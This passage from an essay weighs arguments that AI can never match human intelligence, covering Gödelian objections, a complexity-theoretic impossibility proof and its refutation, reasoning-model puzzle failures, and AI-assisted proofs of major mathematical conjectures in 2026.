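The third step fails because a mathematician can show only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To show that G is true without that condition, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a program with billions of numbers in it.

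The argument would also apply to human brains. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and nobody considers him less intelligent for it. To exempt people from Gödel's limit, Lucas would have to show that human reasoning is consistent and that no computer could reproduce it. But people often contradict themselves, and the second claim is the conclusion he set out to prove.

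Turing pointed out in 1950 that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) finds that claims of this type have repeatedly relied on an assumption of human infallibility, and offers a theorem about the limits of cognition that does not need this assumption. Gödel concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve.

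Penrose accepts that the brain must then do something no computer can simulate, and he looks for it in undiscovered physics. If he is right, digital computers can't match the brain, but engineers might build another machine that uses the same physics. Even if the argument worked, it would show that a computer can't prove one peculiar statement about itself, and an AI could do every job a person can do without proving that statement.

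### The proof that learning is intractable

A more recent argument uses the theory of how long computations take. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, claims to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in a feasible amount of time. Feasible means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

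They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people did in them. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that satisfies this condition in new situations:

P(suitable behaviour) ≥ suitable behaviours / possible behaviours + ε

If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would suit a situation, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, so her program must succeed slightly more often than that. The margin ε can be tiny. The theorem says that even this is intractable, and the proof works by turning a problem already known to be intractable into hers:

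1. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this task is intractable.
3. Suppose Ingenia has a feasible learning method, and she runs it on the labelled strings. If it finds a program that beats guessing, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't.
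4. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so she can't have one.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in the third step. The strings are arbitrary and have nothing to do with people, so a method for learning human behaviour doesn't need to work on them. The proof shows that no feasible method can learn *every* pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

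Nothing in the proof depends on people, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, though neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

I think this reply is decisive against the proof, but it doesn't show that learning will succeed, and Guerzhoy says so.

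Another gap between the theorem and real machines is that the result, as Neerlandistiek (2024) reports it, holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", while working systems have such assumptions built in. Image networks, for example, look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless on random strings. Intractability is also about the worst cases. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, that programs now solve many practical examples of problems that students once learned to give up on.

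Language models pose a problem for the theorem because it only requires a learner to do better than guessing, and they predict what a person wrote next far more often than guessing would. One success can't refute a result about how difficulty grows, but it suggests that human behaviour is among the patterns that can be learned.

### Brains as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their first premise is that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. In their view, the parts of this system keep changing, and it never settles into a pattern that past samples represent well. Their second premise is that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer.

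The second premise is largely right if a model has to predict what the system will do. In weather, a simpler system, if small forecast errors double every two days, an error of a thousandth of a degree grows to about 33 degrees in a month, so nobody can forecast the temperature that far ahead. But a forecasting program run for a month still produces realistic weather, with storms in plausible places. Similarly, a machine that does a lawyer's work doesn't have to predict what a particular lawyer's brain would do next. Landgrebe and Smith need a further premise, that a machine can be intelligent only by modelling a brain, which is the old assumption that machines must work as people do.

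They have a better argument about data. In an earlier paper they held that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality, because conversations keep developing in ways that no past conversation has. Systems trained on past data do fail when circumstances change. But people also learn from the past, and the argument doesn't explain what people have, and a machine could never have, that lets them cope with change. GPT-4.5's success in Turing's game doesn't settle whether a machine could master dialogue in its full generality, because the game involved only a few minutes of chat, but their paper would hardly lead a reader to expect that success.

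Many other theorems about AI limit something other than its abilities. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists results under headings such as "uncontainability" and "unpredictability of superhuman AI", which concern what people could control or foresee. A result about the unpredictability of superhuman AI would be pointless if such AI could not exist.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Other critics start from what models get wrong. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. It used four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

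"The Illusion of Thinking" found three ranges of difficulty. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, reasoning models were ahead on medium ones, and both fell to zero on hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs and never with ten. Overload alone did not seem to explain the failures, because the models wrote less working when they were close to the collapse, and giving them the procedure for the tower hardly helped.

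Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply argues that the models tested hit limits on answer length, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Lawsen later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained errors, so each point needs checking.

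The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct. A river-crossing puzzle with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three has no solution, yet the test counted every such case as a failure. The point about length is only partly correct. The table assumes about ten tokens for each move, and Claude could write about 64,000 tokens, enough for about 6,400 moves.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no slip, 99% accuracy per move | Chance of no slip, 99.9% accuracy per move |
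|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 0 | 0.03% |

The answer for 13 discs wouldn't fit within the limit, but the answer for ten would have, so the limit doesn't explain the failure at ten. Occasional slips might explain it. A model that gets 99 percent of moves right at every size would solve most five-disc towers but almost no ten-disc ones, with no change in its ability. A person making the 1,023 moves for ten discs by hand would probably slip too. But slips can't explain why Claude failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Perhaps it had seen far fewer worked examples of that puzzle.

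Gary Marcus objected that human errors on the Tower of Hanoi don't excuse the models' failures, since ordinary programs have solved the puzzle for decades. That is fair, but models that failed to list the moves could write a short program that lists them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures without running code, but poor evidence about what a language model can do when it can check its work on a computer.

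### Whether language models can find anything new

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was a much harder test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude released in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, people soon cut it to 300,000 lines, and with great effort to 76,000. A checker rejects any proof that contains an invalid step, so a language model had helped produce an error-free chain of reasoning far longer than the solution to a ten-disc tower. However, the checker catches mistakes along the way, whereas the models Apple tested had nothing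 to correct them.

This refutes the claim that systems built on language models can't reason, if reasoning means getting from premises to a conclusion by valid steps. A critic who says it isn't real reasoning has to name something that a real reasoner could do and these systems can't.

The claim that language models only remix their training text had started to fail six months earlier, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* called new mathematical knowledge the highest bar for AI and accepted that the result met it, but questioned whether OpenAI had succeeded because its new model was cleverer. A mathematician had reproduced the result with a model already on sale, so OpenAI might instead have searched through many problems until it found one its model could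 solve.

Search alone poorly explains a later result, which concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew that the answer was at least four and at most seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that at least five are needed. Gasarch (2026) writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that when he heard OpenAI had raised the minimum to six, he assumed a computer had searched for a bigger network. The model had instead shown that any colouring with five colours would lead to a particularly well-behaved one, and that no such well-behaved colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings before, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colourings.

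That was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and produced 372 families of results, or about one for every eleven problems, so most attempts failed. In June, Fortnow had written that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes texts in which she complained that the paper was horribly written and said that it used a completely new and bizarre code.

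People still did a lot of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints a letter in which Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the October results of what AI can discover alone. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objects that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?". That is a shortcoming for mathematicians, who want to understand why the result is true, but a machine still found the proof.

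Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Defector suggests that physics is "at some level" AI-proof because only experiments can decide between theories. That is true, but human physicists depend on experiments too. The need for experiments will slow machines down, but it would reserve physics for people only if machines could never design or run experiments, and Defector gives no reason to think they never will.

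### Fortnow and Aaronson on P and NP

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, Fortnow predicts that he won't see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". He is in his sixties, so the prediction covers perhaps twenty or thirty years.

The P versus NP problem is whether every puzzle whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many to try. P ≠ NP means that no fast method exists for the hardest puzzles of this kind.

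Fortnow's main reason for pessimism is that a proof must rule out every possible program, including very strange ones. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he imagines a program that, instead of looking for friends, calculates certain numbers from the whole table of friendships and reports a group if two of those numbers are far enough apart. The program wouldn't work, but a proof has to exclude it and infinitely many others. He adds that nobody understands computation well enough to do this, or even knows why neural networks are as powerful as they are.

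A reader replied that Turing's halting proof also rules out infinitely many programs, yet is short. Given any program meant to predict whether other programs will stop, Turing's method constructs one that does the opposite of the prediction. Another reader pointed out that this proof allows programs unlimited time, and that ruling out only the fast ones is much harder. Turing's method also cannot settle P versus NP by itself. So Fortnow is right that the problem is very hard, but we can't infer from this how long it will remain unsolved.

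Aaronson disagrees with him about the timing. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for programs that only add and multiply. It concerns two formulas applied to a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in some minus signs (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Computers calculate the determinant quickly. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. A day later, OpenAI also proved a lower limit on the work needed to multiply large tables of numbers. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he never expected VP ≠ VNP to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now feels "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

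Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about whether methods that work for such restricted programs will extend to all programs. Fortnow says earlier approaches got stuck long before reaching all programs, and Aaronson gives no argument that these methods will do better. He also doesn't name a date. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day before, he asks whether the proof will come tomorrow or in a year and answers, "Who the hell knows?"

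But part of Fortnow's case has weakened quickly. In June he saw a "huge chasm" between Erdős's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems, which include P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. In September, OpenAI solved another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. He says he has given up predicting what it will prove next, except for P versus NP, which he still thinks needs techniques AI won't come up with on its own.

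Other experts have also underestimated the pace of progress. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that in January 2026 he expected the Unique Games Conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years, and it took months. All this makes "not in my lifetime" look overconfident, though not necessarily wrong. In June, Fortnow also predicted that AI would fail on some much easier problems, such as proving that no method can solve one standard puzzle in time that grows only with the square of its size. If AI solves those soon, his longer forecast will be in doubt.

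### Understanding and feeling

Some people accept that machines could do everything people do, but argue that they would still lack something, such as understanding. The best-known argument for this kind of claim is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for Chinese symbols. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything, since the computer also only follows rules for symbols.

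Critics reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole room understands Chinese, much as a brain can understand things that no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics then say that the man's head contains a second system that does understand Chinese. Both sides agree about what the room does, so its behaviour can't settle the dispute.

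For this reason the track record doesn't bear on such claims. If a machine without understanding would prove the same theorems as a machine with it, a proof doesn't change the probability that the machine understands. Deep Blue's victory, a good sonnet and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are not evidence for or against Searle's conclusion.

Playboy's *The Mind Of The Machine* (1968) complains that some people would deny machine intelligence "even if they encountered it", and predicts that when a computer becomes chess champion they will say chess never involved real thinking. The complaint is fair when applied to critics who had treated chess as the test, but not to someone like Jefferson, whose claim was always about experience. A claim about experience can't support a forecast about what machines will do, and Bringsjord went further than Jefferson by making such a forecast.

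### What a proof of "never" would need

Turing could prove that no computer solves the halting problem because he had first defined exactly what a computer can do. A proof that machines can't reach human level would need an equally exact account of what human level requires. Guerzhoy says that repairing the proof about Dr Ingenia would require describing human behaviour mathematically, then showing that no learning method suited to it can succeed. Such a proof might use the fact that people can carry out procedures designed to be impossible to reverse, such as those in cryptography, which would make part of their behaviour unlearnable from examples. But people carry out these procedures with pen and paper, and a machine given the intermediate steps, or already equipped with the procedure as a program, might have no trouble doing the same.

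Exact definitions aren't always enough either. Most results about what computers can't do quickly depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow listed several, including the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which says roughly that solving certain puzzles takes nearly as long as trying every answer. He said these assumptions might be false but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a weaker form of that hypothesis. This also refuted the strong form, so every result that relied on it lost its support.

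Those assumptions were at least precise enough to refute. Lucas needs a theory on which human reasoning is consistent and beyond computation, and Landgrebe and Smith need one on which only a model of a brain could be intelligent. If Kelly is right that nobody knows what intelligence is made of, Lucas, Landgrebe and Smith have no better basis for saying "never" than Hassabis has for his forecast of 2028.
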